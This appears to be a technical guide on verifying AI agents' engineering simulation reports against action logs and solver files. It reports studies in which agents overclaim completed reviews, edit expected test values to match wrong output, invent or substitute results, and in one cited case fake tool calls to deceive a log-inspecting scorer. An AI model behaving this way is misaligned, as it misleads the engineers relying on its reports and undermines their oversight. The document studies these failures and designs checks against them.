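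Asking a language model to choose from more outcomes has its own drawback, which Yang and Wang measured in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), before their work on collapse loads. They used 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and an impossible one. When the only statuses were "solved" and "cannot solve", three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies. All 12 mentioned the flaw, but in 11 of them the model answered a corrected problem and marked the original as solved.

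In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push up but not pull down. The stated loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version includes a gauge reading that shows the same end 2.84 mm down. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, set the reading aside, solved the rest and reported "solved". A careful reader would find the bad gauge reading mentioned in the response, but software that checks only the status would not detect it.

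Yang and Wang then replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of flaw and a reason. These are the results for the three models that completed both versions:

| Model | Impossible problems rejected (of 30), before and after | Valid problems solved (of 30), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12, 30 | 28, 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9, 30 | 24, 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27, 30 | 29, 25 |

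The change fixed the missed rejections, but two of the models solved fewer valid problems, mostly because they got more answers wrong. Needless rejections explain little of the drop, since Opus 4.8 wrongly rejected only two valid problems and Sonnet 5.5 none. The new status brought no overall benefit for Sonnet 5.5, which already rejected nearly every impossible problem. "Flawed" is also a different judgement from "not established", which nobody seems to have tested as an option for agents reading simulation results. Letting fixed code assign the outcome after the agent has finished would avoid the drop in valid problems solved.

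Many undecided results also take little work to settle. The motor mount needs one missing run and a finer mesh. The bracket would pass at a factor of 1.2 if a finer mesh brought its error below 8% without raising its stress. To find out whether a rule is too strict, an engineer can apply it to several parts whose strength is known from tests and count how many sound ones it leaves undecided.

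## Checking claims about the work the agent did

A report also describes the work behind its numbers, in sentences such as "a mesh study was performed", "all load cases were reviewed" and "results were validated". An engineer has to check these sentences against the agent's action log, which records every command the agent ran and everything its tools returned, because the solver's numbers can't confirm such claims. If the log shows the agent did not do the work, the sentence is an overclaim.

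| Claim | Log entry that must exist | File that must exist |
|---|---|---|
| "A mesh study was performed" | Completed solver runs on at least three meshes, and a command that read the reported quantity from each | A mesh and a result file for each run |
| "All load cases were reviewed" | A completed run for every load case in the specification, and a command that read its results | A result file for every load case |
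| "Results were validated" | A command that opened measured data and compared the simulation with it | The measurements |
| "Reaction forces balance the loads" | A command that added up the reaction forces after the final run | An output file that contains reaction forces |
| "The error was fixed" | A rerun of the case that failed, after the last edit | A result file newer than the input file |

The engineer should look at each command's output as well as the command, because many tools show an agent only the first part of a long file.

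Suppose an agent analyses a pipe support with eight load cases, and its report contains the first three claims in the table. The log of this invented case reads:

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 09:10 | The solver completes load case 1 on three meshes |
| 10:05 | The solver completes cases 2 to 5, 7 and 8 on the fine mesh; case 6 stops with an error |
| 10:50 | A script prints the peak stress for cases 1 to 5 |
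| 11:00 | The agent makes the base plate thinner |
| 11:05 | The solver completes case 1 again on the fine mesh |
| 11:20 | The agent compares the stress in case 1 with a beam formula |
| 11:30 | The agent writes the report |

The agent did run a mesh study, but on the old, thicker plate. The claim about load cases is false. The agent read the results of five of the eight cases, case 6 has no result, and only case 1 has a result for the final design. "Validated" is also false, because a beam formula is another calculation, not a measurement. If the report quotes only the final stress in case 1, every number in it will still match the solver's files.

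### OverclaimBench

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents make such claims. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five file-review tasks: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a release check, a review of mathematical proofs and a summary of a software team's backlog. None of the tasks was a simulation. Each had 100 to 519 files to read and one to four planted defects. The agent had to write a one-page brief and explain how it had scoped its review.

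The team ran each of twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three software tasks, which left 1,140 runs. A program searched everything the tools had returned to the agent and counted a file as read if at least one line unique to that file appeared. When files were missing from that output, a language model classified how the agent had described its coverage.

Agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). In 622 of those runs (80.4%), the report was misleading because it claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

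| Coverage, and how the agent reported it | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 273 of 650 (42%) |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 367 of 478 (77%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed defects even more often, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. An honest report therefore doesn't mean the review was thorough, but the reader does learn from it that work remains.

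Even agents that opened every file missed a third of the defects. About 18% of these agents had read less than half of the lines. The agents reported a defect 83% of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in the tool output, and 2% of the time otherwise. For a simulation, this means checking that the agent read the relevant values from each load case, not just that it opened the file.

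The 80% figure may be too high for a short simulation job. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks demanding, because smaller sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The closest engineering equivalent is probably a long specification or a folder with dozens of load cases.

Every prompt in the test asked the agent to describe the scope of its work, so that request is not enough. An engineer could instead ask for a table with a specific result from every load case, such as the peak stress and its location. A missing case would leave a blank row, and a script could compare the other rows with the solver's files.

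### Reports from everyday coding work

Overclaims are also common outside tests. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim contradicted the agent's records or went further than the records supported. A claim that goes further than the records may still be true, but the reader has no evidence for it.

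Yang and colleagues also collected 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent then withdrew or corrected. About 69% of these overstated the success of the task, sometimes after the agent had done real work on it. One agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. But its code discarded every command because each began with a comment, and the user found the same errors after restarting the server. An agent that corrects a boundary condition and reports that the flow now converges could make the same mistake if it doesn't rerun the case.

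Agents' admissions of failure seem much more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built or improved other agents and then reported on their work. The record did not support nine of the reports, and in all nine the agent claimed to have finished. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure. An engineer with little time should therefore check claims of completed work first.

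A second model can do some of this checking if it gets the log as well as the report. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that extracts each claim and compares it with the log. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that penalises both missed overclaims and false alarms. Simply asking the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims scored about 80%, so this simpler check is also worth doing.

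### Self-checks in finite element code

A claim such as "all checks passed" can match the log and still be weak evidence that the work is correct. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) extended FEM-Bench to 17 harder tasks, including permanent deformation of metals and vibration of solids. Six models wrote finite element code, tested it themselves and revised it before submitting. Of 1,020 runs, 926 ended with a submission, and 249 of those submissions failed the researchers' tests.

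Language models then read the logs of the 249 failures and labelled the faults in the agents' checks. One submission could have several faults.

| Fault in the agent's checks | Failed submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few situations tested | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested only a perfect cube, and its code failed on a distorted mesh |
| Checks too general to confirm the numbers | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 relied on properties such as the symmetry of the stiffness matrix |
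| Check shared the code's own error | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the expected results |
| Agent bent the test, or its reading of the test, to fit the result | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Agent changed the code after the last test | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a strain formula, which then gave impossible negative values |
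| Tolerance too loose | 11 (4.4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so an answer of zero would have passed |

The percentages apply only to failed submissions. The 71 checks that shared the code's error are about 8% of all 926 submissions. The labels are also uncertain because the three judging models agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model decided the rest.

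For each check in a report, the engineer should find out where the expected value came from. A value from a handbook, a measurement or the specification can expose an error in the model. A value that the agent derived from its own reading of the problem may contain the same error as the model. The engineer can also see in the log whether the agent changed the expected value or the tolerance after a check failed. Such a change can be justified, but the report should give the reason.

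A different agent can also write the checks. Hamdi and colleagues paired a coder with a tester that worked from the specification and could run the code but not read its source. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, 79 of 85 submissions were correct. In one run with the roles reversed, the first version of the code reproduced an exact solution for a uniform deformation almost perfectly. The tester tried other loads and meshes and exposed two errors, which the coder corrected.

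Without a tester or the ability to run code, Fable 5.1 solved 87% of the tasks and Astra solved 82%. The researchers did not test either model alone with the ability to run its code, so some of the improvement may come from running the code and not from the tester.

### Fluid simulations in OSWorld-Science

*OSWorld-Science* tests tasks closer to the work an engineer would delegate. Twelve models each attempted 14 OpenFOAM tasks, and 91 of the 168 runs failed. In four of the failed runs, the agent delivered data from a textbook formula or a small program of its own instead of from the simulation. Two of the four concerned flow between rotating cylinders, which has an exact textbook solution. The analysis does not cover whether the agents disclosed the substitution.

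Comparing an agent's numbers with simulated values may not reveal that the agent got them without a simulation. In a heat conduction task for Ansys Fluent, a commercial CFD program, GPT-5.6 Luna calculated its answers from a mathematical series, which the instructions forbade. The answers passed because they were within 0.003% of the simulated values and the tolerance was 0.1%. The log is the only evidence of how the agent got them. In two other Fluent runs, out of 168, the agent Qwen-CUA invented values and declared the task finished.

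An agent can also run a useful check and ignore the result. The benchmark's example is one run by GPT-5.6 Sol, which simulated turbulent flow in a channel correctly but lost digits when it exported the velocities. The task required at least eight significant digits, and the exported file had six. The agent then calculated the mean velocity from that file:

- required mean velocity: 17.5451965
- mean velocity from the exported file: 17.5451976

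The two values differed in the eighth digit, which was enough to reveal the problem. The agent still declared the task done, with 59 of its 100 steps unused. To support a claim that a check passed, the log must contain the value, the tolerance and a comparison between them.

The benchmark counts a broader group, the 18 of 91 failed OpenFOAM runs in which the agent declared the task done without noticing a wrong setting or a damaged export. The agents' checks mostly covered row counts and file shapes, which can reveal a missing file but not a wrong value.

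### Laboratories' own measurements

AI companies now test their own models for false claims that a task is complete, and publish the results in system cards, their safety reports on new models. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for such claims, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work.

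Digital Applied (2026) relays a result from Anthropic's card of June 2026. Models had to summarise a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

In OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 wrote a misleading report in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews (75%). A failed test leaves an error message in the session, while an unread file leaves nothing. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two results, though nobody has tested that directly. If it does, an agent is likely to mention that load case 6 crashed, but much less likely to mention that it never opened the results of load case 7.

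The same card also describes problems in Anthropic's own daily use of Claude Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), which summarizes that part of the card, reports that Anthropic drew on 886 real sessions and found that the model skipped verification steps that took almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. An agent that skips an easy check because it expects the check to pass will usually be right, so the exceptions are easy to miss.

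### Proposed causes

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of success. If a grader sees only the final report, a claim of complete work may score better than an honest account of partial work. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported and never had to learn the difference between finishing a task and claiming to have finished it. The team did not test either explanation.

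The best evidence for the first explanation is second-hand. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. OpenAI may still be right about the cause, but its remedy did not solve the problem for long file reviews.

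Yang and colleagues cite a related case in which a model trained to simulate software environments learned to insert assurances of success into its output. This raised its scores from a judging model without making the simulation more accurate.

Long contexts are a weaker explanation. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, but the largest set of files in OverclaimBench took up only 76% of the smallest limit among the proprietary models tested. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material also claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Agents did read the smallest share of the lines in the two tasks with the most text, so length may help explain why they leave work unfinished, but not why they fail to say so.

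Some agents hand parts of a job to subagents, which are further copies of a model that work separately and report back. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them, according to Smyth and colleagues. To measure the effect of delegation, the team ran six models another 1,200 times, and either required or prohibited subagents:

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
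|---|---|---|
| Runs | 600 | 600 |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports | 276 | 183 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Delegation made the reviews more thorough and reduced the total number of misleading reports by a third. But when a review was still incomplete, the main agent was less likely to disclose that. This is consistent with main agents passing on claims they have not checked, although the experiment did not trace individual claims from subagent to report. When a simulation is split between several agents, the engineer also needs the subagents' logs, because the main agent's log may contain only their summaries.

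### Error and deception

These studies mostly can't show whether a false claim was an honest mistake or an attempt to mislead. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made no assumption about intent. They compared each report with the agent's own tool records, so their 80.4% is the rate of misleading reports, whether or not the agent meant to mislead.

Some cases look like confusion. In an *OSWorld-Science* task that used the speech-analysis program Praat, MiniMax-M3 opened a code editor by accident. The editor stayed on screen for more than 25 steps while the agent described labelling the recording and saving it in Praat. It then reported the task as complete. In some OverclaimBench runs, a model given a single faulty proof restated the faulty step in its correct form and certified that it had checked the argument line by line. The model may have recognised a familiar proof and stopped reading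 closely.

Inventing results or replacing a correct expected stress with the code's output is harder to excuse. Even then, the agent may have concluded that the original test was wrong.

Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no long-term strategic deception. It also found the model less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to follow instructions to assert things it knew were false. It is therefore safer not to give an agent a report template that already contains "results were validated", because the agent may leave the sentence in even if it is false.

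The difference between error and deception matters most for the log. A confused agent leaves an accurate log, so the checks in this section will catch its false claims, but a deceptive agent might falsify the log as well. Smyth and colleagues describe one serious example from an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. During a security test, OpenAI agents that expected a scorer to inspect their logs experimented with tampering, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Nobody has reported anything similar in engineering simulation, but software outside the agent's control should still write the log and store it where the agent cannot edit it, since this takes little effort.

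## Checking the simulation behind an accurate report

A report can match the solver's files and the action log exactly and still mislead if the agent simulated the wrong problem. The usual cause is a silent error, a mistake in a simulation that finishes without an error message. A solver doesn't warn about a wrong load or flow direction, because either would be valid input for another problem.

*PhyNiKCE* (Fan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent system, built on ChatCFD, that sets up simulations of flows from published studies of an airfoil and a nozzle. Fixed rules keep its settings physically compatible. Of 100 runs, 51 matched the published case and 39 broke down. The other ten ran to completion with valid physics but solved the wrong problem. For example, the agent set the airfoil's angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the flow, to 0° instead of the requested 10°. The rules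 could not catch this because 0° is compatible with all the other settings.

About one in six of the 61 runs that finished properly were therefore wrong. The system used models from 2025, so newer agents may do better.

A load in the wrong unit is just as easy to miss. If the input file uses newtons and the agent enters 5 for a load of 5 kN, every stress comes out a thousand times too low. A missing support can also go unnoticed if the remaining ones hold the part in place. If a beam with an evenly spread load should rest on three evenly spaced supports, leaving out the middle one makes its peak bending stress four times as high and its sag almost 40 times as large, but the solver still finishes normally. In a flow simulation, the agent may stop the run before the drag has settled and report the average so far.

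### Independent checks in order of cost

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the input file with the request | Wrong angle, load, unit, material or physical model | Anything the request left out |
| Compare the reaction forces with the specified load | Wrong size or direction of the load; a missing support, if the forces are listed separately | Wrong material, wrong support stiffness, coarse mesh |
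| Balance mass and energy | Missing heat sources, lost mass, some runs that stopped too early | Wrong angle of attack, wrong turbulence model |
| Make a hand calculation or set a bound | Errors of a factor of two or more | Small errors, and wrong inputs that the calculation shares |
| Refine the mesh or run for longer | Coarse mesh, unsettled flow | Wrong inputs |
| Compare with an experiment | Wrong physics, and most large errors of other kinds | Errors that happen to cancel, and conditions nobody measured |

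The checks above refinement in the table need no new simulation and usually take minutes.

### Comparing the input with the request

The engineer lists every condition in the request and writes the value from the input file beside it, in the same unit. Suppose the request was to simulate the airfoil at 50 m/s and a 10° angle of attack, and the airfoil lies along the x-axis of the mesh. The inlet velocity should then be about (49.2, 8.7, 0) m/s. An input file with (50, 0, 0) has the right speed but an angle of attack of 0°.

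The engineer should use the final input file, because a repair can change the problem being simulated. The *PhyNiKCE* system averaged nine rounds of repair per case, and the version of ChatCFD in the same test averaged 22.

An agent can also change part of what it was asked to do. Somasekharan and colleagues asked their system to compare four turbulence models, which are simplified equations for the effects of turbulence, on a flow over a sudden drop in a channel floor. They asked for one of the four to be a Reynolds-stress model and for all four to use the same mesh. The system replaced the Reynolds-stress model with a second version of k–ε, one of the other models. It also used four different meshes, with 26,960 to 38,068 cells. A vision model that inspected the results found other problems, but neither change appears in its recorded verdicts.

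The comparison is easier if the agent records where each setting came from. In CFD Forge, the system built by Oza and colleagues, the language model extracts only the values the user stated. For one request, it extracted three values, and the system filled in nine defaults and labelled them. An engineer can check the three values against the request and decide whether the nine defaults are acceptable. A person should do this review because the agent may repeat its own misreading.

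### Reaction forces: a load ten times too small

Suppose a request specifies 5,000 N at the end of a steel arm, and the report gives a peak stress of 18.4 MPa. The yield strength is 250 MPa and the required factor of safety is 1.5, so the margin of safety is 250 / (1.5 × 18.4) − 1 = +8.1. The stress matches the solver's file, and a mesh study shows it has converged.

The engineer adds up the reaction forces and gets 500 N. The supports have to carry all the load in the model, so the model contained only a tenth of the intended 5,000 N. The input file shows that the agent divided by ten twice when spreading the load over ten nodes, so it entered 50 N at each node instead of 500 N.

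In a linear model, stress and displacement are proportional to the load, so every stress in the report is a tenth of its true value. At 5,000 N the peak is 184 MPa and the margin is 250 / (1.5 × 184) − 1 = −0.09, so the arm does not meet the requirement. The mesh study could not reveal the error because the stresses on all the meshes were too low by the same factor, which left the percentage changes between meshes the same.

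Multiplying by ten gives a quick estimate, but the engineer should correct the load and rerun the case. The estimate is wrong if the model includes contact, yielding or large deflections. It is also wrong if the model has other loads, such as the arm's own weight, that the agent entered correctly.

The engineer has to compare the reactions with the load in the request, not the load in the input file. A solver balances whatever load the file contains, so in this example the reactions and the file's load would both be 500 N. An agent could truthfully report that "reaction forces balance the applied load" even if it had applied the wrong load.

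The total reaction force is also a weak check on the supports. Wilke's agents analysed the shelf bracket with three versions of its wall fixings, each under the same evenly spread 200 N load. The peak stress ranged from 799 to 2024 MPa and the deflection from 6.6 to 11.2 mm, although the reactions must add up to 200 N in every version. Listing the force at each support is more informative. In the beam on three supports, the middle one should carry five-eighths of the load, so finding no force there reveals the error. Comparing moments as well as forces can reveal a load in the wrong place.

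### Mass and energy balances

In a steady flow, mass must leave at the same rate as it enters, and energy must balance too. If a cold plate puts 2,000 W into 0.1 kg of water per second, the water should warm by 2,000 / (0.1 × 4,186) = 4.8 °C. A report of 0.48 °C suggests that the agent entered a tenth of the heat. For this check too, the heat and the flow rate have to come from the request.

A large mass-flow imbalance shows that a run is unusable, but not why. In an early version of CFD Forge, the language model chose the physics settings for a nozzle simulation. It named a turbulence model in its reasoning but set the solver to laminar flow, and it entered the surrounding air pressure as the pressure at the outlet. The run ended with a mass-flow imbalance of 50.8%. The run was also very short, so the wrong settings may not have been the main cause of the imbalance.

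Requiring inflow to equal outflow can reject a sound simulation if the flow is still changing. In Oza and colleagues' simulation of supersonic flow over a step, 16% less gas was leaving the channel than entering it. The rest was accumulating behind a shock wave moving upstream. When the check included this stored gas, the remaining error was less than one part in ten billion. But a perfect balance doesn't show that the result is accurate, because this type of solver conserves mass even when the mesh is too coarse for accurate results.

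### Hand calculations and bounds

For a thin airfoil at a small angle, the lift coefficient is roughly 2π times the angle in radians, or 1.1 at 10°. A symmetric airfoil at 0° has no lift. A quick comparison with this formula would therefore have exposed the wrong angle in the airfoil run, though it would not reliably distinguish 10° from 9°, where the formula gives 1.0.

A similar calculation reveals an inconsistency in published results. Somasekharan and colleagues list seven simulations of a jet by Reynolds number, which here is the jet's speed times the width of its slot, divided by the viscosity. The slot is 0.01 m wide and the viscosity is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s. The first case is labeled 60 and has a peak speed of 0.09 m/s, which agree. The last is labeled 600, but its peak speed of 0.60 m/s gives a Reynolds number of 400. A jet at 600 should leave the slot at 0.90 m/s. Either the label or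 the speed is wrong, and a graph of the results against the labels could put this point in the wrong place.

Wilke's pipeline has a formal version of this check. Before running the solver, an agent calculated that the bracket's stress should be between 300 and 1000 MPa and its deflection between 3 and 25 mm. The simulated peak stress exceeded 1000 MPa in six of the seven runs. Another agent attributed these peaks to the singularity at the screw holes, found that the average stress at the corner agreed with the hand-calculated 480 MPa, and gave the check a conditional pass.

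A singularity could reasonably explain the high stress, but it has little effect on deflection, and the deflection with the load at the tip was also above its bound, at 33.75 mm. A more likely cause of the extra deflection is flexing at the bend and the screw holes, which the agents' beam formula leaves out. Checking a result against a bound is of little use if an agent can accept the result after explaining only part of the excess.

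The bounds were also too wide to catch an accidental doubling of the load, which would have raised the corner stress from 480 to 960 MPa. And they were based on the same wrong dimensions as the simulation, so the two could agree and both be wrong. Weighing the bracket would have exposed the wrong dimensions, because the real one weighs 170 g and one with the agents' dimensions would weigh 118 g.

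Wilke demonstrated the pipeline on this one bracket, so it has no measured detection or false-alarm rate. The checking agents also run on the same language model as the agents they check.

### Longer runs, finer meshes and experiments

Refining the mesh shows whether it is fine enough, and running for longer shows whether the flow has settled. Agreement with theory can't replace either test. Oza and colleagues stopped one nozzle simulation after 1 millisecond, when the conditions at the exit were within 0.7% of theory. The flow had not settled, and the mass imbalance was 1.35%, above the limit of 0.1%. In a 6-millisecond run of the same nozzle, the flow settled, but the exit pressure differed from theory by 1.8%.

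In their cube simulation, mentioned earlier, the flow was still changing even though it looked settled. Over the last part of the run, the mean drag drifted by only 0.075%, and images from four different times were almost identical. But from the first half of that period to the second, the average size of the sideways force grew by a factor of 2.10, exceeding the limit of 1.25. The team chose this limit after running the simulation, although any limit below 2.10 would have given the same result. The sideways force was still only about 0.5% of the drag, so an engineer who needs just a rough drag figure might accept the run, but the growing oscillation could still change the mean drag.

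If there are no measurements, an engineer can test the physical model against a much more detailed reference simulation. In one of Somasekharan and colleagues' studies, air flows over a row of hills, separates from the surface and rejoins it further along. The rejoining point was at 7.73 hill heights with a standard turbulence model and at 4.51 in the reference simulation. Most of that gap presumably comes from the turbulence model, so a finer mesh would not close it.

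This comparison stops being independent if the agent has used the reference data to adjust the model. In a related study, the system tried 44 modifications to the turbulence model and kept the one that best matched the reference friction on the hill, which reduced the error by 7.9%. The modification acts at fixed positions along that hill, and nobody has tested it on another shape. An engineer should therefore withhold some measurements from the agent.

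### A vision model that inspects the flow

Two systems build such checks into the agent's work. In AI CFD Scientist, the system by Somasekharan and colleagues, a vision model inspects images of each completed run and either accepts the run or sends it back. To test it, the team took one accepted run from each of four types of flow and damaged copies of it in four ways:

| Change to the copy | Copies flagged |
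|---|---|
| Deleted results that the request required | 4 of 4 |
| Changed the request to demand a value the run could not reach | 4 of 4 |
| Overwrote results with zeros or otherwise unusable values | 4 of 4 |
| Cut the run short | 2 of 4 |
| No change | 4 of 4 |

The vision model detected 14 of the 16 planted failures, but it also flagged every undamaged copy. It accepted only two of the 20 cases, and both were damaged, so in this test its acceptance was no evidence that a run was sound.

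Somasekharan and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the test. The requests mentioned outputs, such as a frequency spectrum, for which the test produced no images, and they say this mismatch does not occur in normal use. The missing images may also explain some of the 14 detections.

In the two failures the vision model missed, the team had shortened the run and changed the planned end time to match, so the run looked complete. The team recommends running a fixed test of whether the results have settled before giving the images to the vision model. None of the planted failures involved a wrong load or flow direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the vision model would detect an angle of 0° instead of 10°.

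The vision model did catch a real error in the comparison of turbulence models. A script that calculated how far behind the drop the flow rejoined the floor returned −0.0383 step heights for three turbulence models. A negative distance makes no sense here, and three identical values suggest a fault in the script. The vision model flagged the values, and the system did not rank the turbulence models. Two other agent systems obtained distances of 6.6 to 7.8 step heights for the same task.

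### Fixed rules for runs that only look finished

In CFD Forge, fixed code, not the language model, determines whether a run is accepted. Oza and colleagues wrote a list of numerical checks for each type of flow. The list for the nozzle has 20 checks, including limits on mass imbalance and on how much the flow may still be changing.

To test this arrangement, the team created 18 faulty records by changing one value at a time in the record of an accepted run. In one, for example, they marked the solver as not having completed. They also used 16 states from real runs and two records in which a bug in a check made a healthy run look faulty. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite judged each record several times, with and without the results of the fixed checks.

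| Who decided | Faulty records accepted | Real states wrongly accepted | Healthy runs judged correctly despite the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code alone | 0 of 18 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 2 |
| CFD Forge: the model proposes, fixed code decides | 0 of 53 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 10 |
| The model, with the check results | 0 of 53 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 10 |
| The model, without the check results | 50 of 53 | 7 of 79 | 5 of 10 |

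Five of the 18 faults were in values that the model could not see without the check results. It accepted 12 of the other 13 in all three attempts, usually because the run had reached its planned end time.

Once the model had the check results, it never proposed accepting a run that had failed a check. The test therefore supports the checks themselves, but it can't show how well the fixed code would stop a model that ignored the results. The instructions also differed between the set-ups, and a stronger model might do better without the checks.

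Checks based on fixed rules can themselves be wrong. One check mistook a routine start-up message for a fatal error, so CFD Forge rejected a simulation that passed after the team corrected the check. Another miscounted the mass when a run restarted. Both bugs held back healthy runs, which wastes time but does not let a bad result through.

Automatic checks can also miss a misreading of the request. CFD Forge builds each case from the values that its language model extracts, so if the model extracted Mach 2 from a request for Mach 3, the resulting run could presumably pass every check. The engineer still has to compare the input file with the original request.

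## Automating the comparison between report and raw data

An engineer can check a report with four claims by hand, but a report on eight load cases may contain a hundred, and the agent may rewrite it after every design change. Much of the comparison with the raw data is mechanical, so a program could do it before anyone reads the report.

### The steps of a checker

The program needs the report, the solver's files, the action log and a specification that lists the load cases, limits, required factors and tolerances. It then works through these steps:

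1. Split the report into claims. Every number must belong to a claim, and so must every word on a list of verdicts, such as "converged", "safe" or "acceptable".
2. Classify each claim as a number, a derived number, a comparison, a verdict or a statement of work.
3. Bind the claim to its source, which means naming the file, run and field, along with the load case, location and unit.
4. Recompute the claim from that source with fixed code.
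5. Compare the result with the report at a stated tolerance.
6. Mark the claim "supported" if the two agree and "contradicted" if they disagree. Mark it "unsupported" if it has no source or the source doesn't settle it.
7. Block the report if it contains a contradicted claim or an unsupported verdict. Otherwise release it, with a visible flag on any other unsupported claim.

A language model can propose the claims, their types and their sources, because that takes some reading of prose. Fixed code should do everything from step 4 onwards. Its task depends on the type of claim:

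| Type | Example | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "The tip sinks 10.8 mm" | Reads the named field and applies the named operation, such as a maximum |
| Derived number | "The margin of safety is +0.12" | Evaluates the required formula from sourced inputs |
| Comparison | "Drag fell 0.4%" | Reads both runs, confirms that their conditions match, and compares the change with its error |
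| Verdict | "Within limits" | Applies the rules for "met", "not met" and "not established" |
| Statement of work | "All load cases were reviewed" | Searches the action log for the required entries |

If the report calls a part acceptable but the rules return "not met", the claim is contradicted. If the rules return "not established", the claim is unsupported. *VeriFin* (2026) describes a similar three-way result for financial claims. It plans the metric, period, unit, inputs and calculation for each claim, then returns "verified", "violated" or "abstain".

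For a number copied from a file, the only tolerance should be rounding. If the file holds 212.47 MPa, the checker should accept 212.5 but not 212.4. It should read the stored result instead of rerunning the solver, because a rerun may not reproduce every digit. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes an agent system for optimising the shape of parts. Its solver can add numbers in a different order each time, so the system needs a special setting to replay a session. The checker should account for the much larger mesh error when it judges digits, comparisons and verdicts, but not when it checks whether a number was copied correctly.

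### The bracket report

This is the result for the bracket report, using the judgements from the earlier checks:

| Claim | Type | Source | Result | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Peak von Mises stress is 212.40 MPa" | Number | Fine-mesh result file | 212.4 MPa; the report omits the location and load case | Supported, with a flag |
| The five digits of "212.40" | Precision of a number | Peaks on all three meshes | Estimated error about 27% | Unsupported |
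| "a 30% safety margin" | Derived number | Peak stress, yield strength, required factor of 1.5 | Margin of safety −0.13 | Contradicted |
| "The mesh is converged" | Verdict | Peaks on all three meshes | Stress still rising | Contradicted |
| "the bracket is within limits" | Verdict | Peak stress and the 184 MPa limit | Not met | Contradicted |

The checker blocks the report. A stricter version might return "not established" for the last claim because the stress has not converged, but it would still block the report.

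The agent doesn't directly state what work it did, but "converged" implies a mesh study. The files from three meshes support this, so the checker can report to the engineer that the agent did the study but drew the wrong conclusion.

A simpler program that only searched the files for each number would find 212.4 and accept the reported stress. It would not find 30, but it would not find a correctly calculated margin either, because the solver files contain neither number.

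### Finding the right source

Binding is the hardest step and probably where most errors occur. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied research papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. People labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A check that only searched for each number anywhere in the files accepted 87 to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

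Such a search would be even weaker on a stress field. The finest mesh of Wilke's shelf bracket had 171,504 nodes and a peak stress of 1651 MPa. That averages about ten nodes per 0.1 MPa between zero and the peak, so almost any plausible reported stress would match the value at some node.

Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, measured the same kind of error in finance. They gave three agents 540 questions about documents that companies and investment managers had filed with the US regulator. For each number in an answer, their program records the source, what the number refers to and how the agent derived it. It then gives three separate verdicts:

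- Value: do the digits and arithmetic match the source?
- Binding: does the number describe the entity, concept, period, unit and scope that the answer names?
- Support: is the source authoritative and up to date, and does it back both the number and its meaning?

One question was how many shares of a games company the Point72 investment group held. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which it had copied correctly from a filing. But that was the number held by one firm in the group, and the whole group held 2,854,645. The answer passed on value but failed on binding and support. Claims that passed on value but failed on binding made up 82% of the failing claims for Claude Opus 5.5, 77% for GPT-6 Astra and 68% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

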